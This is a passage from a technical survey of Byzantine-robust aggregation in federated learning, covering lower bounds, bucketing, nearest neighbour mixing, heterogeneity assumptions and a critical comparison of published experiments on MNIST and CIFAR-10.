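The example leads to a general lower bound. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training algorithm, there are problems on which the squared length of the gradient at the final model is at least of order δG², where δ is the Byzantine fraction and G² is the bound on heterogeneity.

The proof compares two situations that the server cannot tell apart. In both, there are 25 clients, up to five of which may be Byzantine. Twenty have the loss x²/2 and five appear to have the loss (x − 5)²/2. If all 25 are honest, the optimum is 1 and the variance of the gradients is 4. If the last five are Byzantine and send gradients that merely match that loss, the optimum for the honest clients is 0.

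The server receives the same messages in both situations, so it must produce the same model in both. The best compromise is 0.5, where the squared gradient is 0.25 in both situations, because any other choice makes the squared gradient larger in one of them.

Momentum and client records can overcome the earlier lower bound for memoryless rules because attackers who imitate random noise deviate more consistently than real noise does. These methods fail when clients hold different data, because an honest client with unusual data deviates just as consistently as an attacker imitating one. Larger batches do not help either, because the proof already assumes that the server receives exact gradients. Only outside information, such as trusted data that include the unusual cases, could distinguish the honest client from the attacker.

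The bound shrinks when there are fewer attackers or the clients' data are more alike. If 1% of clients are Byzantine instead of 20%, the unavoidable error is on the order of a twentieth as large. The practical question is therefore how close a rule's error can come to δG².

### What momentum leaves behind

Client momentum deals with only one of the two reasons why honest updates differ. Allouah and colleagues show that the expected variance among honest momentum vectors is at most about

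3σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β) + 3G²

where σ² is the gradient noise and β the momentum parameter. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the first term from 0.16σ² to 0.015σ². The second term stays the same because a client's running average approaches that client's own true gradient, which still differs from everyone else's.

If the seven clients' gradients were noisy, momentum would remove the noise and leave the server with six values near 0 and one near 5. The median would then return 0 more reliably than it would without momentum.

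Combining momentum with a robust rule therefore leaves an error floor. In Allouah and colleagues' convergence theorem for client momentum, the terms containing σ² vanish as training continues, but a term of 36κG² remains, and lowering it requires a smaller κ. Krum and the medians have a κ of roughly 1 or more even with a single attacker, whereas the lower bound suggests that κ could shrink in proportion to δ. Two methods achieve this by mixing the updates before the server applies the robust rule, a step known as pre-aggregation.

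### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which has three steps:

1. The server puts the n updates in random order.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates each and averages each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages.

A bucket that contains several kinds of honest client is more representative than any one of them, so the bound on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors falls from ρ² to ρ²/s. But one Byzantine update corrupts its whole bucket. If every attacker lands in a different bucket, the number of bad vectors stays the same while the total falls by a factor of s, so the Byzantine fraction rises by the same factor. With 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, buckets of two leave 13 vectors, of which up to five are bad, so the Byzantine fraction can rise from 20% to 38%.

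A majority of buckets is sure to stay clean in the worst case only if the bucket size s is at most n/(2f), rounded down. For seven clients and two attackers the limit is 1, which rules out bucketing. Buckets of two would not help anyway, because if the update of 5 shared a bucket with a 0, that bucket would average 2.5, the other three would average 0, and the median would still be 0.

Bucketing helps when the honest clients are divided more evenly. In the earlier case, where half of them send −1 and half send +1, a single attacker who sends +1 moves the median to 1, although the honest mean is 0. With 12 honest clients on each side and buckets of two, in most rounds several buckets pair a −1 with a +1, and the median of the bucket averages is 0.

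The exception is a round in which every pair contains two equal values. The median is then 1, as it was without bucketing. This has a probability of about one in 5,600, so it should happen roughly twice in 10,000 rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that suitable bucketing reduces the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median to order δρ². The bucket size depends on δ. If few clients are Byzantine, the server can use large buckets, and if none are, it can put all the clients in one bucket, which gives the plain mean. The proof for Krum requires fewer than a quarter of the clients to be Byzantine, while the proofs for the medians allow any fraction below a half.

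The bound for the coordinate-wise median also contains the number of weights in the model, which would make it useless for a neural network. Karimireddy and colleagues suspect that this comes from how they measure the noise. Allouah and colleagues later added up the variances of the individual coordinates, which gave them a κ for the median that does not depend on the number of weights.

Bucketing also changes which updates a rule selects. In one test with 20 clients, Krum almost always chose an update from a Byzantine client that had trained on flipped labels. With buckets of two or three, its choices were spread more evenly over the clients.

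### Nearest neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing adds randomness even when clients compute exact gradients. For any random order, there is a set of updates for which identical values fall into the same buckets, so mixing has no effect in that round. An attacker can do the most damage in such rounds.

Their alternative, nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), involves no chance. For each update xᵢ, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, counting xᵢ itself, and replaces xᵢ with their average:

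yᵢ = (1/(n − f)) Σ xⱼ, over the n − f nearest neighbours of xᵢ

The server then applies a robust rule to y₁, …, yₙ. Unlike bucketing, NNM leaves it with n vectors, and most of them still come from honest clients.

In the example with seven clients, n − f is 5. Each 0 is averaged with four other zeros and stays 0, while the update of 5 is averaged with four zeros and becomes 1. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum still return 0, as any rule with a finite κ must. But the honest vectors' mean squared distance from the true mean of 1 has fallen from 4 to 0.8.

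In the example with 25 clients and one attacker, n − f is 24. Each +1 becomes the average of 13 values of +1 and 11 of −1, which is 0.083. Each −1 becomes the average of 12 of each, which is 0. The median is then 0.083 in every round, compared with 1 before mixing. Bucketing usually gives exactly 0 here, but it occasionally has a round with an error of 1, which NNM never does.

The reason NNM works is that two groups of n − f clients, chosen from the same n, can differ in at most f members. Each honest client therefore averages over nearly the same group as the full set of honest clients. An attacker can replace an honest client in that average only by being at least as close to xᵢ as the client it replaces, which limits the damage. Allouah and colleagues use this to prove that

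(variance of the mixed honest vectors) + (squared shift of their mean) ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (original variance)

The shift has to be included because mixing can move the honest vectors away from the true mean as well as bring them closer together. In the example with seven clients, mixing moves the average of the honest vectors from 1 to 0.2.

If a rule has coefficient κ, applying it after NNM gives a coefficient of at most

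κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

When f is small, κ′ is of order f/n, which is the best order any rule can achieve. The following table applies the formula to the medians with 100 clients, using the upper bounds on κ that Allouah and colleagues prove. The last column gives the smallest κ that any rule can have.

| Byzantine clients | Median alone | Median after NNM | Minimum for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
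| 1 | 4.08 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 4.46 | 2.30 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5.06 | 5.39 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 7.11 | 16.2 | 0.33 |

With one attacker the guarantee improves tenfold, but with more than about nine it gets worse. These guarantees are upper bounds, so the rule itself may still improve. NNM doesn't improve the trimmed mean's guarantee at any value of f, because the trimmed mean's κ is already of order f/n. But Allouah and colleagues found that the trimmed mean performed much better with NNM, and they suggest that analysing typical rather than worst-case inputs might explain why.

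The theorem also does not explain the gains they measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Between 12% and 47% of the clients in those experiments were Byzantine, and at those levels the formula does not guarantee any improvement for any of the four rules they tested.

They also measured the ratio that κ is meant to bound, which is the aggregation error divided by the spread of the honest vectors. They did this in each round on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, two of them Byzantine. Under both ALIE and inner-product manipulation, the ratio was consistently lower with NNM than with bucketing, and it varied less from round to round.

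### Reading the convergence bound

The effect of κ on training is easiest to see when clients send exact gradients. Allouah and colleagues state that after T rounds with learning rate 1/L, the server can select a model whose squared gradient is at most

4κG² + 4LΔ/T

In the first term, κ depends on the aggregation rule and the number of attackers, and G² depends on the clients' data. The term does not depend on the number of rounds, so this error remains however long training lasts.

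The second term is the ordinary optimisation error, where Δ is again the initial excess loss and L bounds how fast the gradient can change. Doubling the number of rounds halves this term. Once it is much smaller than the first term, further training barely improves the guarantee.

The proof follows the loss from one round to the next. If the aggregate R differs from the true gradient ∇f, one step changes the loss in such a way that

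‖∇f‖² ≤ ‖R − ∇f‖² + 2L · (decrease in loss)

The definition of κ bounds the first term on the right by κG². Over a whole run, the decreases in loss add up to at most Δ. The average squared gradient over all the models in the run is therefore at most κG² + 2LΔ/T.

The larger constants come from choosing a single model at the end. The server does not have the true gradients, so it chooses the model whose aggregate has the smallest norm. The published proof treats that aggregate as the true gradient, which is not always correct. Accounting for the difference raises the long-run bound from 4κG² to 9κG², but does not change the order of the error or the bound on the average over the run.

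The guarantee is loose even for a simple problem. In the example with seven clients, G² is 4 and the proved κ of the trimmed mean is 6.67, so the bound on the average squared gradient levels off at 26.7. This bound allows the model to be about 5.2 from the optimum, but the two attackers who imitate the majority leave it only 1 away.

The theorem for exact gradients also matches the lower bound only up to a constant factor. When five of 25 clients are Byzantine, Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below 0.083G². The corresponding upper bound on the average squared gradient for the trimmed mean is 2.67G², 32 times as large. The proofs show how the error grows with the number of attackers but leave its actual size very uncertain.

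### When one model suits every client

The lower bound depends on honest clients whose data pull the model in different directions even at the optimum. If a model is flexible enough to fit everyone's data at once, all the honest gradients become zero at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues express this by replacing the fixed limit G² with

mean squared distance of honest gradients from their average ≤ B²‖∇f‖²

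Suppose the honest gradients must be close together whenever the average gradient ∇f is short. Near an optimum ∇f is short, so attackers have less and less room to submit harmful gradients that look honest. Under this condition, the squared length of ∇f can fall to zero despite the attackers, at the same rate as when all clients hold the same kind of data.

This is plausible for overparameterised models, which have enough weights to fit all the training data. For example, suppose one client's loss depends only on the first weight and is lowest at 1, while another client's depends only on the second weight and is lowest at 2. The model (1, 2) minimises both losses, although the clients' gradients point in different directions elsewhere.

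The robust rule's error has to shrink as the honest gradients get closer together. A median after bucketing achieves this automatically because its error depends on the current spread. With centered clipping at a fixed radius, attackers can keep sending vectors that differ from the clipping center by the full radius, however close the honest gradients are. Karimireddy and colleagues leave open how to design an adaptive radius with a similar guarantee.

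Their theorem also requires B² to be less than 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant in the aggregation error bound. For the geometric median with bucketing, the smallest c the proof gives is 16. If one client in eight is Byzantine, B² must be below 1/120, so the typical distance between an honest gradient and the average must be less than a tenth of the average gradient's length. The two clients above far exceed this limit, because their gradients give B² = 1 everywhere. The condition is sufficient for the proof, but training may well converge without it.

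Karimireddy and colleagues found that B² fell on MNIST as they enlarged a small image network. This supports the idea that larger models reduce the problem, but only for a task that one model can fit well. They write that the condition typically holds in realistic settings, but it cannot hold exactly when clients' data give different answers for the same input. For example, if two people type the same words and then continue differently, no single prediction will be ideal for both, whatever the model's size.

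### A lower breakdown point

A fixed G² is often unrealistic because the honest gradients may move further apart as the model moves away from the optimum. In the example used for SCAFFOLD, client A has the loss x²/2 and client B has the loss 3(x − 1)²/2. Their gradients are x and 3(x − 1), which differ by 97 at x = 50 and by 197 at x = 100. No finite G² covers every model, so the bound 4κG² does not apply even to this simple problem.

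Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, point out that this happens in ordinary least-squares regression. They build on an earlier paper, *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), which combines the two measures:

mean squared distance of honest gradients from their average ≤ G² + B²‖∇f‖²

For clients A and B, either G² = 1.125 with B² = 0.5 or G² = 0.75 with B² = 1 is enough, since a larger value of one allows a smaller value of the other.

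Under this broader model, the largest tolerable fraction of Byzantine clients is no longer one half. As Toso and colleagues report, the earlier paper proves that the breakdown point is

1/(2 + B²)

The limit on the fraction of attackers is the usual 50% when B² = 0, 33% when B² = 1, and 10% when B² = 8. It applies to the whole class of problems with a given G² and B², so a particular problem in that class may tolerate more attackers.

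If the honest clients form m equally large groups and each group's loss depends on a different weight, then B² is m − 1 and the formula gives a breakdown point of 1/(m + 1). At that point, there are as many attackers as clients in one honest group. With ten groups, the breakdown point is 1/11, so 110 clients would include ten attackers and ten honest groups of ten clients each.

Suppose the first honest group's data favour a value of 1 for the first weight. The ten attackers claim that it should be −1, and the losses of the other 90 honest clients do not depend on it. The server has ten clients on each side and no basis for choosing between them. An honest majority does not help if only a few honest clients have data on the point in dispute. For example, if only one honest hospital has cases of a rare disease, a single Byzantine hospital can contradict it, and the server cannot tell which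 is right.

The unavoidable error also grows as the fraction of attackers approaches the breakdown point. The lower bound is proportional to

(f/n) / (1 − (2 + B²)f/n) · G²

With B² = 3, the breakdown point is 20%. The factor multiplying G² rises from 0.2 when 10% of clients are Byzantine to 3.8 when 19% are.

The matching convergence proof requires κB² < 1. A rule with the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would meet this condition up to the breakdown point. Rules with a larger proved κ have a guarantee only for milder heterogeneity. With five attackers among 25 clients, the trimmed mean's bound of κ ≤ 2.67 requires B² < 0.375, whereas the smallest possible κ would allow any B² below 3.

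### Deriving the difference between clients from their data

G² and B² are hard to use in practice because a server does not know either of them. Toso and colleagues instead derive the spread of honest gradients for regression, where each client's data follow an explicit statistical model. In the linear case, client i observes inputs X and outputs

Y = θᵢX + noise

and the true coefficients θᵢ differ from client to client. In each round, an honest client computes a gradient on τ new examples. The squared distance of honest gradients from their average, averaged over the run, is then bounded by three terms, up to constants:

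- the mean squared difference between the clients' true coefficients
- the average squared gradient times a factor ω², which shrinks as 1/τ
- an error from noise in the outputs, which also shrinks as 1/τ apart from a logarithmic factor

The second term plays the role of B². In the earlier theory, B² is a given property of the problem, but here the server can make it arbitrarily small by requesting larger batches. The condition κB² < 1 therefore becomes a requirement on the amount of data, and any fixed κ satisfies it once τ passes a certain threshold, as long as fewer than half the clients are Byzantine.

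This does not contradict the lower bound. After a long run with very large batches, the error is still of order κ times the mean squared difference between the clients' coefficients, because more examples improve the server's estimate of each client's gradient but do not reduce the differences between clients.

Much of the improvement comes from the assumptions. Every honest client's inputs must have the identity matrix as their covariance, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The clients' losses then have the same curvature, and the difference between two clients' expected gradients is the same at every model. Clients A and B above violate this assumption because their curvatures are 1 and 3, and larger batches would not reduce their B².

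Toso and colleagues note that rescaling the inputs can make their covariance the identity if the server or clients know the original covariance. This works directly when all clients share the same original covariance, because if each client used a different rescaling, the same coefficients would mean different things on different clients.

The batches can also be impractically large. The theorem requires inputs whose length never exceeds a limit R, and the minimum batch size τ grows with (R² + 1)². If the inputs have identity covariance, R² must be at least their dimension. For 100-dimensional inputs, one output, 20 honest clients, 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives at least 186,000 examples per client in each round, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

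These examples also have to be new in every round. A service with a steady stream of data might supply them, but a hospital that trains repeatedly on the same records would not. Toso and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear regression, where they also assume that the inputs follow the same distribution on every honest client. This assumption allows similar inputs to have different outputs on different clients, but it excludes hospitals with different patient populations.

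In some distributed systems, the server can avoid the problem because it holds the whole training set and distributes it to the clients. Karimireddy and colleagues cite volunteer computing and training in a public cloud as examples. Methods for these systems can give the same examples to several clients and compare the gradients they return. A wrong gradient then can't be attributed to differences between the clients' data, but the server needs the access to data that federated learning is designed to avoid.

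## Controlled experiments on clients with different data

The proofs leave a wide gap between the error no algorithm can avoid and the maximum error guaranteed for a particular rule. Simulations show where in that gap a rule's error falls on particular data, though most are run by the researchers who proposed the defence being tested.

### Bucketing on MNIST

Karimireddy and colleagues ran two tests on MNIST in which the difficulty comes from the clients' data. In both, different clients held different classes. In the first, all 20 clients were honest, but the classes were unbalanced, and each had a fraction as many images as the one before. The second was the mimic test described earlier, with balanced classes and five attackers among 25 clients. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with and without bucketing, which averages random groups of updates (here pairs) before the server applies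 the aggregation rule.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |

Without attackers, the coordinate-wise median was 18 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging, and bucketing recovered 15 of those points. The imbalance alone did not cause the loss, since every rule reached at least 97.7% when the researchers spread the same unbalanced images evenly over the clients. Under the mimic attack, bucketing brought the geometric median close to plain averaging and raised Krum by 16 points, but only to 53%.

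No rule clearly beat plain averaging in either test. Mimicry does little harm to an average, so these results measure what robust rules lose on skewed data rather than how much protection they provide.

The accuracies also understate the damage. Karimireddy and colleagues write that the models below 90% had learned only the two or three largest classes. Such a model would score 20% to 30% on balanced test images, so the test images must have been unbalanced too. If each class was half the size of the one before, the three largest held 88% of the images and the three smallest only 0.7%. Even the model trained with the plain mean could then have scored its 98.75% while misclassifying every image in the three smallest classes.

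Centered clipping stayed within about a point of the plain mean throughout, as expected of a rule that rarely clips. Karimireddy and colleagues set its radius to 10/(1 − β), where β is the momentum parameter, so the radius is 100 for β = 0.9.

They then tried stronger attacks on label-sorted data, again with five attackers among 25 clients. Bucketing improved almost every rule under almost every attack. Under ALIE and inner-product manipulation, the rules needed bucketing as well as client momentum. In a test with 53 clients, larger buckets sped up training, but buckets of two were enough and still worked when nearly a quarter of the clients were Byzantine.

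Based on this evidence, Karimireddy and colleagues strongly recommended centered clipping for practical use. They suggested the geometric median with bucketing and client momentum when a suitable clipping radius is hard to find.

### Nearest neighbour mixing against bucketing

Allouah and colleagues tested bucketing under harder conditions. They trained a small image network on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and split the data using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1. All methods used client momentum with β = 0.9. The five attacks included optimised versions of ALIE and inner-product manipulation, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds.

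Each method's score was its lowest average accuracy across the attacks. Krum scored 10.2% alone, 36.1% after bucketing and 70.1% after nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), which averages each update with those closest to it. In the same order, the coordinate-wise median scored 19.5%, 42.8% and 75.2%, and the trimmed mean scored 27.5%, 42.8% and 79.0%. Training without attackers reached 98.0%, 19 percentage points above the best combination, the trimmed mean with NNM.

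Mixing did not always help. Under ALIE, the geometric median reached 92.0% without mixing, 81.3% after NNM and 39.8% after bucketing. Its worst result without mixing was 57.9%, so bucketing lowered its worst case.

The number of clients was unfavourable to bucketing. Pairing 17 updates leaves nine buckets, and four attackers can corrupt four of them, one short of a majority. Having nine buckets also explains why the median and the trimmed mean give identical results after bucketing, because dropping the four highest and four lowest of nine values leaves only the median.

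On CIFAR-10, Allouah and colleagues used milder splits, with α = 1 and α = 10, because the task is harder. Two of the 17 clients were Byzantine. Under ALIE, the coordinate-wise median with bucketing stayed at chance level (10%) even with α = 10, and the geometric median with bucketing barely reached 30%. Every rule did better with NNM than any rule did with bucketing. Under label-flipping, the differences were small.

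Bucket size may account for some of this lead. Allouah and colleagues note that the median and the trimmed mean were again equivalent after bucketing. If the trimmed mean drops two values at each end, there can have been only five or six buckets, each holding three or four updates. Two attackers can corrupt two of these, whereas with buckets of two, the size that Karimireddy and colleagues had found sufficient, they could have corrupted at most two of nine. The theory of bucketing allows the larger size, but the comparison may not reflect how people would use the method.

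The MNIST figures are also the highest accuracy reached at any point in a run. A real server may have no labelled data to identify that point, so the figures overstate the practical performance of any method whose accuracy peaks and then declines.

Krum reached 86.8% accuracy under the mimic attack in this experiment, compared with 37.3% in the earlier one. Both experiments used the same dataset and attack, but they differed in the data split, the number of clients and the accuracy measure.

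### Client momentum on skewed data

The recommendation to combine a robust rule with client momentum came mostly from tests in which the clients held similar data or the server also used bucketing. Xu and colleagues found that whether momentum worked better on the clients or on the server depended on how similar the clients' data were.

When CIFAR-10 images were evenly mixed across clients, the client-momentum methods withstood attacks better than plain gradient descent and heavy-ball momentum on the server, but the order generally reversed when the images were divided unevenly using a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5. The 40 clients, 20% or 30% of them Byzantine, trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. When the attackers sent the honest average with its sign reversed, one version of server momentum beat the corresponding version of client momentum by 5.9 points with 20% Byzantine clients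 and 6.7 points with 30%. Under the mimic attack, the researchers' own method, Byrd-NAFL, which uses Nesterov's momentum on the server, led the runner-up by 13.8 and 10.2 points respectively.

The results on MNIST, with 500 clients and α = 0.1, were less uniform. A client-momentum method beat Byrd-NAFL under the sign-reversal attack when 30% of clients were Byzantine, but it degraded severely under mimicry. When 40% were Byzantine, one server-momentum method beat Byrd-NAFL under mimicry, and another dropped sharply under sign reversal.

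Xu and colleagues also trained a small text classifier on Sentiment140, a collection of posts labelled as positive or negative. When the data was skewed and six of the 20 clients were attackers, Byrd-NAFL had the highest accuracy under all four attacks, between 72.3% and 75.9%. Under the sign-reversal attack it reached 73.3%, compared with 76.9% on evenly mixed data, although that test had eight attackers.

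Xu and colleagues argue that client momentum performs poorly because the momentum vectors drift apart when clients hold different data. The theory only partly supports this, since momentum does not reduce the spread caused by different data but should not increase it while the model changes slowly. Their aggregation rule, Krum, may also contribute because it returns a single client's vector. When the vectors are noisy, Krum selects different clients from round to round, and server momentum averages the selected vectors. Client momentum removes the noise, so Krum may keep selecting the same client for many rounds and train the model mainly on that client's data.

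If so, the problem is the pairing of client momentum with Krum, and Karimireddy and colleagues had advised against using Krum on skewed data without bucketing. The comparison also left out ALIE, one of the attacks client momentum was designed to counter. The inner-product manipulation attack it used multiplied the honest average by −10, which makes the malicious vectors conspicuous. The experiment is good evidence that client momentum can hurt when the server uses Krum alone on skewed data, but much weaker evidence about client momentum combined with centered clipping, bucketing or NNM.

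### Looking for structure in scattered updates

Distances between whole updates don't reliably identify malicious clients when honest clients' updates are far apart. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use the training history to find a better space for measuring these distances. They assume that the aggregated updates of successive rounds lie close to a few shared directions, and that noise and client-specific variation lie mostly outside those directions.

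The server keeps the last 50 aggregates and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. It then projects each new update onto those directions and uses Krum's scores to select several of the projected updates. Finally, it discards any selected update whose component outside those directions is longer than a threshold taken from past aggregates, and averages the rest. The method needs no record of individual clients, so it suits systems in which clients seldom return.

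Tripathi and colleagues tested SpectralKrum on CIFAR-10, using 100 clients and a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1. Ten clients took part in each round. With two attackers using adaptive steering, which keeps malicious updates close to the main directions, SpectralKrum's accuracy averaged 49.7% over all rounds of training. This was higher than the geometric median's 39.6% but lower than the 51.0% reached by Multi-Krum, which has no spectral step.

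The geometric median beat SpectralKrum in the other six conditions, including the one without an attack, where it reached 57.8% and SpectralKrum reached 44.5%. SpectralKrum's threshold may explain part of that gap. It comes from aggregates, in which most client-specific variation has cancelled out, so an honest client with unusual data is likely to exceed it.

Under label-flipping, SpectralKrum reached 39.0%, compared with 57.1% for the geometric median. Updates from clients that train on wrong labels can lie along the main directions, so the length of the remainder does not help detect them. Tripathi and colleagues report this limitation and do not claim general superiority. They say the method matched or exceeded Multi-Krum and another spectral defence under the two attacks aimed at spectral methods, but their figures support this in only one of the four comparisons, by less than a tenth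 of a percentage point.

SpectralKrum also scored five points higher under sign reversal than with no attackers. A defence should not benefit from an attack, so differences of this size may partly reflect variation between runs.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid losing honest updates that are outliers. The method requires at least two clients known to be honest. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, and uses the distance between two of the known honest clients as the clustering radius. Updates with enough neighbours within that radius form clusters, and the server uses the known clients to identify the honest cluster. It sets isolated updates aside to re-examine instead of discarding them.

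A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, and the server clusters everything again. If the radius is 1, the first clustering leaves out an honest client that lies 1.8 from the nearest member of the cluster. An artificial point halfway between them is 0.9 from both, so it can connect the client to the cluster. The server discards the artificial points before it averages the real updates.

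The same bridge would admit an attacker at a distance of 1.8. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers are further from honest clients than honest clients are from one another, but mimicry violates that assumption. They also exclude clustered updates that are too far from every known honest client, to stop attackers from forming a chain into the cluster. This rule may still exclude an honest client whose data resemble none of the known clients' data.

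The projection is another weak point, because two directions cannot represent all the ways in which clients with ten classes differ. An attacker can also hide a change in the directions the server ignores. In the paper's analysis, the bound on the squared distance between a retained malicious update and an honest one contains the term 2(n − 1)(d − 2)λ₂, where d is the number of weights in the model and λ₂ is the variance along the second direction. For a model with a million weights, this bound is very loose.

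Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a dataset for news recommendation, with attackers that decide in each round whether to poison. They report that it consistently outperformed existing defences, whether the share of malicious clients was low or high. Unlike Krum and the medians, the method has information from clients known to be honest.

### Different rules fail under different attacks

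An attacker that hides among honest clients calls for a different defence from one that sends enormous values. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) tested the same rules against both. Ten clients held CIFAR-10 images divided by a Dirichlet split with α = 0.3. Three of the clients were Byzantine, and each configuration ran with five seeds.

Plain averaging reached 68.1% accuracy under a stealthy attack modelled on ALIE, but fell to 9.4%, about chance level, when the attackers sent large random noise. Multi-Krum reached 72.6% under noise but only 38.7% under the stealthy attack. The coordinate-wise rules lost accuracy on the skewed data. The median reached 49.2% under the stealthy attack, and the trimmed mean fell to 9.6% under noise, also about chance level.

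The collapse of the trimmed mean is suspicious, because three attackers can't push the mean outside the range of the honest values if the server drops three values from each end. The result suggests that the server dropped fewer. If it dropped two, all three noise values would lie on the same side of the honest ones in about a quarter of the coordinates, and one of them would remain in the average. Multi-Krum, by contrast, was given the true number of attackers.

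Al-Masri's own method, FedTether, is designed to act as plain averaging until it sees a clear outlier. The server measures each update's squared distance eᵢ from the coordinate-wise median and converts it into a score:

zᵢ = (eᵢ − median(e)) / s

The scale s depends on the spread of the distances, but is never less than half their median. A client with a score of up to 3 keeps its full weight. Above 3, the weight falls exponentially, to 14% of its normal value at a score of 4 and 2% at a score of 5.

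FedTether was close to the best result in all three cases, reaching 68.5% under the stealthy attack, 60.0% when attackers reversed the sign of their updates and 72.4% under noise. The geometric median matched it under sign reversal and noise but reached only 60.9% under the stealthy attack. In a test with 50 clients, 20 of which took part in each round, FedTether and plain averaging both reached about 60% under the stealthy attack, while Multi-Krum fell to 22.5%.

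The stealthy attack was mild. Its attackers did not coordinate or observe other clients, whereas the original ALIE attack uses estimates of the mean and spread of honest clients' updates. FedTether did well against the stealthy attack largely by behaving like plain averaging, which failed under ALIE in one of the tests by Xu and colleagues.

Because s has a minimum value, attackers can always send an update whose squared distance is up to 2.5 times the median, or about 1.6 times the typical distance, and keep its full weight. If three of ten clients send the same update at that distance, and all clients hold the same amount of data, they shift the average by nearly half the typical distance in every round. The typical distance is large when clients hold different data, so the shift is large too. Al-Masri leaves the study of attackers who coordinate or adapt to the defence to future work.

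### The results side by side

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The third results column shows Krum for the first three rows and Multi-Krum for the rest. The last column shows the method each source proposes, which for the first two sources is the geometric median after bucketing or NNM.

| Test | Attack | Plain mean | Coordinate-wise median | Krum or Multi-Krum | Geometric median | Proposed method |
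|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues: MNIST, 20 clients, unbalanced classes | None | 98.8 | 80.4 | 89.9 | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Karimireddy and colleagues: MNIST, 5 of 25 Byzantine, sorted by label | Mimic | 92.7 | 64.3 | 37.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Allouah and colleagues: MNIST, 4 of 17 Byzantine, α = 0.1 | Worst of five | – | 19.5 | 10.2 | 57.9 | 75.3 |
| Xu and colleagues: Sentiment140, 6 of 20 Byzantine, α = 0.5 | Mimic | – | – | – | – | 72.3 |
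| Tripathi and colleagues: CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 clients per round, 2 attackers, α = 0.1 | None | – | 48.0 | 51.7 | 57.8 | 44.5 |
| Same | Label-flipping | – | 47.7 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 39.0 |
| Same | Adaptive steering | – | 35.7 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 49.7 |
| Al-Masri: CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 Byzantine, α = 0.3 | Stealthy | 68.1 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 60.9 | 68.5 |
| Same | Sign reversal | 55.1 | 46.9 | 55.2 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
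| Same | Random noise | 9.4 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.4 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the papers differ in their data, their attackers and the result they report. Allouah and colleagues report the peak of each run, Tripathi and colleagues the average over all rounds, and Al-Masri the final round.

### How far the authors' own tests can be trusted

Failure in a test is more informative than a high score. If a correctly configured rule falls to chance level in a repeatable test, it does not offer general protection. A new defence that scores well under five attacks could still fail under a sixth, especially if none of the five was designed to defeat it.

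Configuration is often the weak point of these comparisons, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the methods they compare it with. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by choosing every method's settings from the same list, although they tuned them all under a single attack. Other comparisons test older rules under conditions that their proofs exclude. Bulyan needs at least 11 clients to tolerate two attackers, but Tripathi and colleagues gave it ten per round. FedTether's largest lead over Multi-Krum, 42 points, comes from a run with four attackers among ten clients, but Krum's guarantee covers at most three attackers in a group that size.

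Five seeds are few when runs vary this much. Under sign reversal, FedTether beat plain averaging by 4.9 points, but the standard deviations were 3.7 and 10.7 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that either method is better under this attack. The 63-point gap under random noise is much too large to be explained by this variation.

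Artificial splits also make the clients' differences easier to reconcile than they may be in practice. Sorting images by label or drawing class shares from a Dirichlet distribution changes the proportion of cat pictures each client holds, but the correct label for any given picture is the same for every client. A sufficiently large model can therefore fit all the honest clients at once, and this is the case where the theoretical guarantees are strongest. None of these splits reproduces, for example, the differences between images from two hospitals' scanners.

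The models and tasks are also small. Tripathi and colleagues used a network with about 10,000 weights, and Allouah and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each ran their most skewed tests on MNIST, the easiest of the image datasets. In several experiments, clients sent a gradient or momentum vector after every batch, whereas clients in deployed systems usually train for many steps between reports.

Average accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognise classes that few clients hold, which is the failure that matters most when clients have different data. A model with 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 may correctly classify 72% of the images in nine classes and none in the tenth. If only a few clients hold images of the tenth class, a defence that discards those clients could produce this result and still have a higher average accuracy than other defences. Detecting the failure requires measuring accuracy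 for each class and each client.

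## Independent comparisons and the choice of attacker

Researchers who test their own defence also choose the competing defences, the attacks and the settings. Comparisons by researchers with no defence to promote are more informative, but these researchers must also choose an attacker, and that choice often determines which defence performs best.

### Early common tests

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) released *Blades*, a suite of attacks and defences, because the field had no common basis for impartial comparison. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) compared eight rules under five attacks. Two of the rules were their own, so the comparison was not entirely neutral. One of their rules, ClippedClustering, shortens long updates, groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group.

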